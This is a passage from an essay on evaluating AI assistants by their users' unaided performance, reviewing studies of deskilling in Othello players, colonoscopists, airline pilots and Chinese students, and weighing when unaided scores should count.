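They also matched hint users with people who had taken no hints but had started with similar speed and accuracy. The 24 heavy users, who had asked for hints on more than 40 percent of puzzles, later placed 4.15 of six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 and took 78 seconds. The 36 light users did about as well as their matches. Matching removes differences in starting skill, but boredom could still explain part of the gap, because a person who got bored halfway through would take more hints and do worse at the end.

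### When the best assisted players do worse alone

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, let people talk freely to an assistant instead of using a hint button, which gives everyone the same kind of help. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers gave it the best move for every position and told it to coach the player, but to give the move to anyone who asked.

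In the main experiment, 111 people finished a game of Othello from a late position with the assistant's help, then played two similar endings alone. Another 100 people played all three alone. The score was the number of discs a player held at the end, out of 64. People with the assistant averaged 27.3 discs in the first game, and those without it averaged 21.5. In the later games, the assistant's users were ahead by only 0.25 discs, with a 95 percent interval from −0.58 to +1.09.

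Among the 97 assistant users who finished every game, those who had done better with the assistant tended to do worse alone. Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (unrelated rankings) to +1 (identical rankings), was −0.307. The researchers also classified each player as having done well or badly with the assistant and alone. Of the 29 who did well with the assistant, 11 also did well alone, compared with 45 of the 68 who did badly with it.

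A negative correlation between users' scores with the assistant and their later scores alone does not show that the assistant did more harm to the people it helped more. The correlation compares users with each other, not with how they would have played if they had never had the assistant. Suppose four users hold 40, 35, 25 and 20 discs with the assistant and then 25, 27, 29 and 31 alone. The rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. But if four similar people who never had the assistant also average 28 discs, its average after-effect is zero. In the actual experiment, the comparison with the no-assistant group suggests that any average harm was small, since the interval excludes a loss of more than about 0.6 discs.

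The correlation is still useful to anyone who judges people by assisted work. In this sample, an employer hiring for a job done without the assistant would have done worse by choosing the players who performed best with the assistant than by choosing at random.

The players' messages suggest why. Players who asked for the next move more often did better with the assistant (rho = +0.375) and worse alone (−0.22). Those who explained their own thinking more often did no better with it, but did better alone (+0.36). One player, who opened with "where?!" and then typed "now?" four times, won the assisted game with 33 discs and averaged 24 alone. Another, who rated the assistant as unhelpful, asked whether edge squares are usually better than middle ones, lost the assisted game with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study.

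Thinking aloud may have helped people learn, or it may be what people do when they are already interested in the game. Li and colleagues checked three signs of earlier skill, including a first move that everyone made before the assistant appeared, and none of them explained the link between thinking aloud and playing well alone. But these signs hardly predicted how well people played alone even in the no-assistant group, so they are too crude to show which explanation is right.

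The researchers established one causal link, between how people word a request and the kind of help they get. They reworded real messages and replayed them to the assistant with everything else unchanged. A direct request for the next move produced more direct answers, while a question about the previous move produced more description of the board. The replays involved no players, so they can't show whether asking differently changes what people learn.

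### Misjudging what one can do alone

People already misjudged themselves in this way with search engines. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, found that people who looked up answers online came to believe they had known them, or could have. They also wrongly predicted they would do better on later tests taken without the internet, according to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, a summary from Ward's university.

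In eight experiments with 2,440 people, *Harder Than You Think* found that participants judged their own ability more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to get it. An assistant that answers only when asked might therefore mislead users less about their own ability than one that fills in answers unprompted.

The evidence on AI assistants is mixed. After the unaided Othello games, people who had used the assistant rated their success in those games at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 2.51, although the two groups had played about equally well. The gap suggests inflated confidence, but people gave the ratings after playing, so these were not predictions, and there is no correct rating to compare them with. Better players rated themselves higher in both groups, and the link was about equally strong, so the assistant's users could still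 tell good play from bad.

In the experiment on more revealing hints, people with low starting ability who had three-object hints were the most likely to say they had found a strategy, even though they did worse than the stronger players. *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a statistics course, found a different pattern, in which students with unrestricted AI tended to be underconfident and those without it overconfident.

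People can also judge their own unaided performance accurately but misjudge how much the assistant helps. For the simple tasks in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to need 99 seconds alone and needed 94, but they expected to need 43 seconds with AI and needed 86. People who make this mistake may use an assistant a great deal because they think it saves more time than it does. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students who had not been allowed AI overestimated how much it would have raised their test scores, while the estimates of those who had been allowed it were close to the measured effect.

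### Which measure suits which claim

| Claim about users | What to measure |
|---|---|
| They do much better with the assistant | The availability effect, reported with both scores |
| They can't do the task without it | Their unaided score against a fixed standard, with enough time and a reward for correct answers |
| The assistant made them less able | The after-effect, against a named comparator |
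| They are unwilling to work without it | What they pay for help they don't need, or how often they skip problems once it is gone |
| They overestimate what they can do alone | Their forecast of their unaided score, minus the score |
| They feel dependent | A questionnaire |

Measuring unwillingness takes care because buying help is often sensible. In the later puzzle experiment, buying a hint for 0.1 points was worthwhile if it raised the chance of earning the full point by more than ten percentage points, even ignoring the time it saved. Buying help is a sign of dependence only when people give up more than the help is worth to them.

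Researchers can find out how much people would pay for an AI tool by asking for bids. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a standard method in which each person names the most they would pay, then buys the tool at a separately set price if that price is no higher than their bid. Their bid doesn't change the price, so they have no reason to name a false figure. The purchase included both use of the tool and the chance to earn 50 cents for succeeding at a task. To measure dependence, researchers would also have to let people without the tool try for the same 50 cents. If the tool then raises someone's chance of success from 60 to 80 percent, it is worth 10 cents to them. A bid of 25 cents would suggest either that they overrate the tool or that they would pay to avoid working alone. Asking them to estimate their chances of success with and without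 the tool would help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

To measure whether users overestimate what they can do unaided, researchers have to ask for their predictions after the assisted work and before the unaided test. *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning* (Abel, 2026) is a registered trial that will do this with about 2,000 young adults. Most participants will answer four questions with optional AI hints, and one group will answer them without hints. All will then predict whether they will correctly answer the questions in each subject area on an unaided test.

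The group that practised alone matters because people misjudge their own ability even without AI. Suppose the clerks who practised with the assistant predict they will get eight invoices out of ten right and get five, while those who practised alone also predict eight and get seven. The first group overestimates itself by three invoices and the second by one, so only two of the three can come from practising with the assistant. The predictions also have to be in the same units as the test. Trattner recommends asking people for the probability that an answer is right, because a mark on a slider from "guessing" to "certain" can't be compared with a score.

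## Following users for months or years

The trials described so far lasted a few months at most. Someone who uses an assistant every working day for five years has much more time to lose a skill and to learn to use the assistant well.

Long use could cause mis-skilling, as well as deskilling (losing a skill) and never-skilling (failing to acquire one). *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses "mis-skilling" to describe doctors absorbing an AI's errors into their own reasoning.

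A low unaided score could have several causes. Suppose a clerk who has used an assistant for two years overlooks duplicate invoices when working alone. The clerk may have lost the skill of spotting them, may never have learned it, or may have learned a false rule from the assistant, such as that invoices with different dates can't be duplicates.

To show deskilling, researchers need to test the same people before and after they use the assistant, with equally hard tests and a comparison group. In never-skilling, people have no earlier score, so researchers need to compare them with people who learned the same job without AI and have reached the same stage of training. Such people will be harder to find as AI spreads. For mis-skilling, researchers need a record of the errors each person saw, so they can check whether people working alone repeat those errors more often than other people do.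 Bastani and colleagues did a small version of this when they checked whether Turkish students had picked up the chatbot's wrong methods.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

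In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. As part of a larger randomised trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the tool.

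The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

The patients changed between the two periods, though. Those in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients over 60 and 15 percent of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. After adjustment for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower in the second period. However, the adjustment only divided patients into under 60 and 60 or over, and the centres had not recorded the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

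The timing of the two periods is a bigger problem. The first began in September and the second ended in March, so any effect of season or of a trend over time would look like an effect of AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Data from comparable centres without AI would have shown whether detection fell across Poland that winter.

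Whether the AI was on depended on the date, so doctors could not save difficult patients for the days with AI. But they knew when it was off, and on those days they may have looked less carefully or cared less about the result.

The results of the examinations with AI suggest that something else had changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. In randomised trials, such tools raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so the expected rate was about 36 percent if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. Two explanations fit the data. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups included doctors whose unaided detection had already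 worsened.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall drop. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could easily be chance. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average even when nothing else changes. Comparing each doctor's rates separately doesn't help, because the average doctor did about 42 examinations in the first period and 34 in the second, so few that chance alone could move one doctor's rate by almost 20 points.

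Even if AI caused the whole drop, doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Lower attention could still harm patients, but it would need a different remedy from lost knowledge.

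A longer study found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and compared similar patients examined with and without AI. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving in examinations without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

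*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. That claim is too strong, because the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team. Doctors can also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. The editorial explains the conflict partly by saying that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 Polish doctors were experienced. Still, three years of stable or rising detection is difficult to reconcile with the idea that AI regularly makes doctors worse within months.

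Sánchez (2026) reviews AI in medical diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy, where the Polish result justifies running a randomised study but is a poor basis for estimating how much skill doctors lose.

### Which skills faded in airline pilots

Airlines faced this question decades before chatbots because autopilots and flight computers had taken over much of the flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in automated planes.

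The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. They could still read the instruments and control the plane by hand with few serious errors, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the relevant automation off.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight computer, nearly all of them could still operate the older radio navigation equipment, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway isn't in sight. Six then failed to fly the published heading.

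Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often failed to check other instruments or work out the cause. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 let the plane slow until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much anyone had lost. Navigating without a computer may simply be harder than steering by hand. A 1971 experiment makes forgetting a more plausible explanation. Researchers trained pilots to a set standard and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

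The airline pilots, by contrast, were supposed to follow what the computer was doing. Those whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills only if they stay mentally involved while the automation works. The correlation doesn't establish this, because inattentive pilots might make more errors anyway. If the pattern holds for AI assistants, the skills most at risk are planning a task, keeping track of it and noticing when something is wrong, which people also need for supervising an assistant.

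### Students who started using AI at different times

Pilots and senior doctors learned their jobs before automation arrived, but schoolchildren who use AI are still learning, so their greater risk is never acquiring skills ("never-skilling") rather than losing them.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, using 30 months of school records. In a June 2025 survey, students reported whether they used generative AI and when they had started. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80 percent did by the time of the survey. The researchers matched the answers to students' homework scores, time spent on homework, and results on monthly closed-book exams and the entrance exams for high school and college.

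| Outcome | Time since starting to use AI | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −19 minutes, from about 64 |
| Monthly closed-book exam | 6–10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% |

The percentages are relative to the average score of students who were not yet using AI.

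Nobody assigned students to use AI, so the researchers relied on the fact that they started in different months. For students who started in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is:

> effect(g, t) = E[ Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | started in month g ] − E[ Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | never started ]

Suppose students who start using an AI assistant in September averaged 100 points in August and 81 the following March, while students who never start went from 100 to 101. The first group lost 19 points and the second gained one, so the estimated effect is −20. In this staggered-adoption design, the researchers repeat the calculation for every starting month and average the results, so an unusual event in one month, such as a change of teachers, can't easily produce the whole result.

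The result depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that if the students who took up AI had never done so, their scores would have changed by the same amount as those of students who never used it. Before they started, the two groups' exam scores moved together and differed by only about 0.2 percent on average. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that something else affected students' scores just as they started using AI.

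The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives an example of a shock that could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and their children's grades often suffer. If those children also turn to AI then, the drop will be wrongly attributed to it. Strömberg and colleagues answer that large drops were extremely rare among students who weren't using AI, only five of whom had a drop of more than 20 percent in six months. Hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if such shocks were common, their effects should have appeared in those years. The World Bank accepts that shocks probably explain little of the result.

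Another weakness is that students reported their starting dates afterwards. Teachers asked them to check when they had registered for their AI apps, but the researchers don't know whether the students did. Some students may also have hidden their AI use because the survey came through their school. If AI lowers scores, hidden users in the comparison group would make the harm look smaller.

Students who didn't use AI could have been affected by classmates who did, for instance if teachers made exams easier. The researchers checked for this using exams that were identical across the county and found a similar drop of about 23 percent. Non-users' scores did not detectably depend on how many of their classmates used AI.

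The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker. Students take each exam only once, so the researchers had to use a monthly exam as the "before" score. Across all AI users, the average drop was only 7 percent. The larger figures come from students who had used AI for at least two years, so they started when it was still rare. Harm may have built up over time, as the researchers believe, or these early users may have differed from later ones.

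The monthly effect is also surprisingly big: 1.4 standard deviations, which the World Bank calls extraordinarily large for education research. This is partly because averaging several subjects narrows the spread between students, but the drop in mathematics alone was still 0.84 standard deviations. Yet students saved less than three hours a week on homework, or about 6 percent of their study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students also handed other schoolwork to AI and learned less in class because they had skipped the practice. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not measure either.

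The losses were concentrated among students who rushed their homework. After more than five months of use, 81 percent of AI users finished an assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than the quickest non-users. Users who took as long as non-users scored about the same in exams. These slower users had not been stronger students beforehand, but they may have had stricter parents or known how to study with AI more effectively. Making everyone spend longer on homework might therefore not have the same effect.

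Monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons, so the drop looks more like never-skilling (failing to learn something) than deskilling (losing a skill one had). The entrance exams could distinguish the two. If AI users did worse even on topics they had mastered beforehand, that would be deskilling.

I expect the loss in these schools is real, because the groups were closely matched beforehand and the result is much like the Turkish trial's. I am less confident in its exact size until someone replicates it elsewhere.

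### A month of conversations about the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested people over four weeks, in three sessions two weeks apart. They recruited 105 adults online and analysed the 67 who finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, then judged new items alone.

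Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot. On the new items afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The paper describes this as a decline in people's ability to detect misinformation.

The study had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. People may have grown bored with the task, or the later items may have been harder. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so a single mistake lowered their score by 25 points.

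The test at the start of each session is more informative about lasting effects, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the result is compatible with a serious loss or with none. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions, and that tiredness or short-term dependence explains some of the steeper fall on the end-of-session tests.

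The study could not detect mis-skilling either. Before it began, the researchers removed the six of 55 items that the AI had judged wrongly. That made sense for testing a helpful chatbot, but to study mis-skilling they would have needed to keep some of those items and later check whether people had adopted the AI's bad reasons for believing or rejecting a story.

### Designing a stronger cohort study

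A cohort study follows a group of people over time. Suppose a company with 40 offices wants to know how an invoice assistant affects its clerks' skills over three years. It could first test every clerk without the assistant, then introduce the assistant in ten randomly chosen offices every six months. Clerks in the offices still waiting would show how skills change without it, and the random order would keep offices from going first because they were the keenest.

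The comparison would end when every office had the assistant. The company could keep a few offices without it for the full three years, if managers and staff agreed. New clerks in those offices would learn the job without AI, so they would also serve as the comparison group for never-skilling.

Every six months, all the clerks would check new invoices alone, during paid time and under supervision. If the invoices were harder in the second year, everyone would seem to have lost skill. To prevent this, researchers can prepare several sets of invoices and give them to each clerk in a random order. Taking the tests also gives clerks practice, so a random half of them could take only the first and last tests.

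Usage logs would record how often clerks used the assistant, whether they tried an invoice first, and what the assistant told them. Researchers could use the logs to check the assistant's advice for errors and test for mis-skilling. Survey answers are a poor substitute, as the Chinese starting dates show. The main comparison should remain between offices, because clerks would choose how much to use the assistant.

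Greengrass proposes a similar combination for doctors, with records of how they use AI alongside periodic tests without it. Employers could misuse such records to judge individual doctors, who might then hide their doubts from the system, so Greengrass would restrict access to the records. The proposal is untested. The same concern applies to the clerks, who would have reason to get help secretly if they could lose their jobs over a bad score.

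The assistant will probably change several times in three years. Researchers should record which model each clerk had and when it changed, or they may mistake a better model for a recovery in human skill. Because offices start at different times, the study could compare clerks after six months with the assistant in the first year and clerks after six months with a newer version in the second. Other changes, such as better training, could still account for some of the difference. If the supplier can keep an old version running, a random group of clerks could stay on it.

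Researchers also have to track clerks who leave, because the average unaided score will rise if those who struggle most without the assistant resign.

### Whether people regain a lost skill

Multiplying the result of a short trial does not give the effect of five years of use. In the Chinese schools, the estimated harm to monthly exam scores was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off, so a one-month study would have missed most of it.

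The harm also shrank over time. Students who were five months past starting scored about 25 percent lower in early 2023 and about 16 percent lower in June 2025. The gap narrowed similarly for students who had started in October 2022 and were well past their first five months. They or their teachers may have adapted, or the tools may have improved. So a short trial could also exaggerate the later harm.

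None of these studies took AI away for several months to see whether people's skills came back. Rani and colleagues note that research on other tools has found recovery in some cases and lasting losses in others. Recovery probably depends on why performance declined. Doctors who had become less attentive might recover within days, while pilots who had forgotten a procedure would need to practise it again.

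The Polish centres could have tested this by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI for a few months, with or without refresher training, and tracking their detection rates. A quick recovery without training would suggest the doctors had become less attentive, while a recovery only after training would suggest they had lost skill. The training would need careful design. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice for pilots, but pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that airline training repeats a few familiar failures, which may not prepare pilots for one they haven't seen.

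## Whether unaided performance should count in judging an assistant

Few people would mark down a washing machine because its owners had forgotten how to scrub shirts by hand. Anyone who wants to judge AI assistants partly by how well their users do alone has to explain why assistants are different. The argument has four premises:

1. How well people do with an assistant does not reveal how well they would do without it.
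2. People have reasons to keep some of the abilities involved.
3. Assistants affect those abilities, and some assistants harm them more than others.
4. Researchers can measure the effect at an acceptable cost.

If all four are true, evaluations should report unaided performance next to assisted performance. Which assistant is better depends on who is using it and for what, so the one whose users score higher unaided isn't necessarily better.

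### The person and the assistant as one system

The facts behind the first premise are fairly clear. In the mathematics program that FutureEd described, students' scores on supervised word problems fell from about 80 percent to about 60 percent after the release of ChatGPT, while their unsupervised scores rose. But someone could accept this and still object to testing people without their tools, arguing that a person and a tool they always use form a single thinker.

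Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend a view of this kind in *The extended mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add that taking such a tool away lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. On this view, a clerk's bad score without the assistant shows only that the experimenters removed part of what the clerk thinks with.

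Most AI assistants fit this account badly. Otto nearly always consults his notebook when it is relevant, can easily get the information from it, and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers add, more tentatively, that he consciously accepted each entry in the past. An assistant's answers mostly don't meet that last condition, because they are new to the user. A user who checks them is not trusting them automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook, but one who doesn't check will miss errors. Clark and Chalmers also concede that there might be a problem if the notebook were often unavailable when Otto needed it.

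Even if an assistant becomes part of someone's mind, what they can do without it is still worth knowing. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people carry everywhere are interesting in their own right. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, withdrawing an assistant could harm its users more than withdrawing an ordinary product, which gives them more reason to find out how they would cope. *Position* (2026), which applies the extended mind to AI, warns about people handing over their judgment to AI with no plan for how their own role should change, and does not treat deskilling as the basic problem.

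### Reasons to keep an ability

Users can lose an AI assistant at short notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company was ordered on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it switched them off for every customer. The White House cleared both models nearly three weeks later, according to Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers didn't lose all AI help. People can also lose an assistant by changing jobs. The Week's *‘Deskilling’* gives the example of a doctor whose new employer doesn't have the tool.

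*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people may cope badly when they have to take over from an automated system. It is mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator stands by. The operator gets little practice but usually has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one.

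The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Not all of this carries over to AI assistants. Bainbridge expected physical skills to fade, but Casner and colleagues found that the airline pilots they tested had largely kept theirs. Bainbridge also recommends shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, as it is in a lot of office work. If the invoice assistant fails, the clerks can often wait until the next day. A human backup is needed much more during surgery or a flight.

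People also need some unaided ability to catch an assistant's mistakes. Bainbridge was pessimistic about this, since companies often install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator who is supposed to check them. The philosopher Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, describes a study that suggests when checking works. People were better than an AI at telling similar birds apart, and the two together did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, and people made the results worse by overruling it too often. So the skill of checking is worth keeping only where people can still improve on the AI's results.

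People can sometimes check work they could not do themselves. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert who judges AI's work and takes responsibility for it, but may not be able to produce it. The right unaided test for these experts would be to find errors in a report rather than write one. But Rousse and Scapini warn that AI appears to be eroding the entry-level work through which people have learned to judge quality.

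Basic skills matter for more advanced ones in other fields too. Liu and colleagues chose fractions for their experiments partly because people who struggle with them tend to struggle with later mathematics, although this doesn't prove that one difficulty causes the other. Some tools are useful only to people who already know a good deal. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of a stethoscope, which is no help to a layperson.

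Some people want to have the skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cite research in which people report a better quality of life when they develop and use their skills than when they passively consume finished products. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that some abilities are part of a good life whether or not they are useful. Someone who let an AI do all their thinking about what to aim for would be no better off, however good its choices were.

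### Calculators, freed time and better AI

People had similar worries about pocket calculators. Appiah says that calculators weakened mental arithmetic but let more people do calculations, and that few people miss the chore of long division on paper. His essay gives no figures for how much arithmetic skill people lost. But even if they lost a lot, most adults seem to manage well without long division.

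The example shows that evaluators should not treat every drop in unaided performance as harm, but it does not show that everything people hand over to AI is equally dispensable. A calculator is cheap, works offline, almost never gets a calculation wrong, and leaves its user to decide which calculation to do. Even so, estimation is still useful to people who own one. Someone who multiplies 48 by 52 and sees 24,960 should notice that the answer has one digit too many. A sensible test of calculator users would include estimation and leave out long division.

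A person who gives up one skill may also gain time for a better one. In Appiah's example, once accountants had spreadsheets, they could spend less time adding up columns and more time on tax strategy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a system often deserves priority if it frees people's judgment for harder questions, even if they lose a narrow technical skill.

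If accountants who use spreadsheets get worse at arithmetic and better at tax advice, an arithmetic test alone will make spreadsheets look harmful. This is a good reason to test other skills as well. But evaluators shouldn't assume that people spend the time they save on learning. The ChatGPT users in Barcaui's trial seem simply to have studied less.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI keeps getting more reliable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* suggests that doctors' lost skills will therefore matter less over time. Bainbridge came close to the opposite conclusion, that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

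Suppose an assistant used to fail on one day in 50 and now fails on one day in 1,000. Failures are 20 times rarer, so the total damage falls unless each failure does more than 20 times as much harm. People who are out of practice will handle a failure worse, but probably not 20 times worse. The harm could grow that much if the organisation has also dismissed its backup staff and thrown away the manual procedures. Better AI therefore weakens the case for keeping most everyday skills, but much less so where a rare failure could be catastrophic and people are still the backup. Even there, people need the skill less if a second, independent system can take over.

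### Blaming the assistant or the user

A developer could accept all of this and still blame the users. In the second fraction experiment, 61 percent of the people with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and only those people later did worse than the control group.

But an assistant's design affects what people get from it, as the gap between the tutor and the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial showed. And if most people use an assistant to get answers, an evaluator who wants to predict its effect on users has to test it with people who use it that way. The score applies to that assistant with those users and may not hold for others.

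The time and money needed to test unaided performance are a stronger objection to long studies than to short ones, because a developer may replace a model before a year of follow-up ends. A test in the same session can take 15 minutes per person. A long study may also still be useful after the model is replaced if its findings are about a design choice, such as whether to give full solutions.

Adults also have a right to delegate. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who uses AI to draft the routine parts of grant proposals and wouldn't mind getting worse at writing them, because delegating leaves more time for science. Evaluators shouldn't overrule this choice, but they can publish an unaided score without doing so. The neuroscientist can ignore the score, and a student who wants to learn to write can use it. The right to delegate is a much stronger objection when a developer responds to such scores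 by making an assistant withhold answers from everyone.

Some delegation is also hard to reverse. Chai and Railton worry that people whose skills have deteriorated may begin to doubt whether they are in a position to question their assistant. They cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people deferred to AI even when they already had evidence against its advice. When a doctor delegates a diagnosis, the patient bears most of the risk, so the doctor's right to delegate doesn't settle whether unaided performance should count.

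### How much weight to give the unaided score

Suppose a randomised trial compares two assistants. People who use Assistant A score 90 out of 100 with it and 55 later without it. People who use Assistant B score 80 with it and 70 without it. Which is better depends on p, the share of future tasks that people will do without AI. Their average scores will be:

> A: 90(1 − p) + 55p = 90 − 35p
>
> B: 80(1 − p) + 70p = 80 − 10p

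The two averages are equal when 25p = 10, so p = 0.4. A gives the higher average if people will do less than 40 percent of their tasks alone, and B does if they will do more.

This treats all tasks as equally important. If a task done alone matters s times as much as one done with the assistant, the tie moves to:

> p = 10 / (10 + 15s)

| How much more an unaided task matters (s) | Share of unaided tasks at which A and B tie |
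|---|---|
| Half as much | 57% |
| The same | 40% |
| Twice as much | 25% |
| 5 times as much | 12% |
| 10 times as much | 6% |

If people work alone on only one task in 100, those tasks would have to matter 66 times as much as the others for B to catch up. That could be true for an airline pilot, but it is hard to imagine for someone who writes product descriptions.

Small trials will often not settle which assistant to choose. Suppose the 15-point gap between the unaided scores has a confidence interval from 5 to 25. Even if the assisted scores are exact and all tasks matter equally, the two assistants could tie when anywhere from 29 to 67 percent of tasks are done unaided. The calculation also assumes that the assisted scores will stay the same. If A's users gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes, their assisted score of 90 will fall, and B will tie with A at a lower share of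 unaided tasks.

Appiah uses similar reasoning to defend AI in colonoscopy. In pooled data from 24,000 patients, AI assistance raised overall detection by about 20 percent, so Appiah concludes that combining doctors with AI is plainly beneficial even if individual doctors become slightly less sharp. A rough calculation supports this for hospitals that nearly always have the tool. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the randomised trials, and lowers it by six when it is off, as in the Polish study, patients as a group benefit unless doctors do more than 57 percent of examinations without it. The calculation takes the Polish drop at face value and assumes that lost skill doesn't also lower the results with AI.

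### A traveller, two doctors and a hiker

An unaided score doesn't matter for a traveller who uses a translation app to order dinner during a single weekend in Budapest. They will probably never have to order in Hungarian again, and if the phone dies, they can point at the menu. The extended mind is a poor guide to when such scores matter. Clark and Chalmers say that information in a guidebook consulted once would hardly count as one of the reader's beliefs, and the same should go for the app. Otto's notebook, which he relies on as his memory, does count as part of his mind, but losing it would be a disaster for him.

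A trainee and a consultant (a senior specialist) may need different evaluations even if they use the same diagnostic tool. The consultant already has the skill and could lose it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that this loss, called deskilling, is the easiest kind of harm to detect, because doctors' scores drop on tests they used to pass, and in principle the simplest to repair, by restoring the practice they have lost. The trainee has no earlier skill to recover and will probably have to supervise AI for decades.

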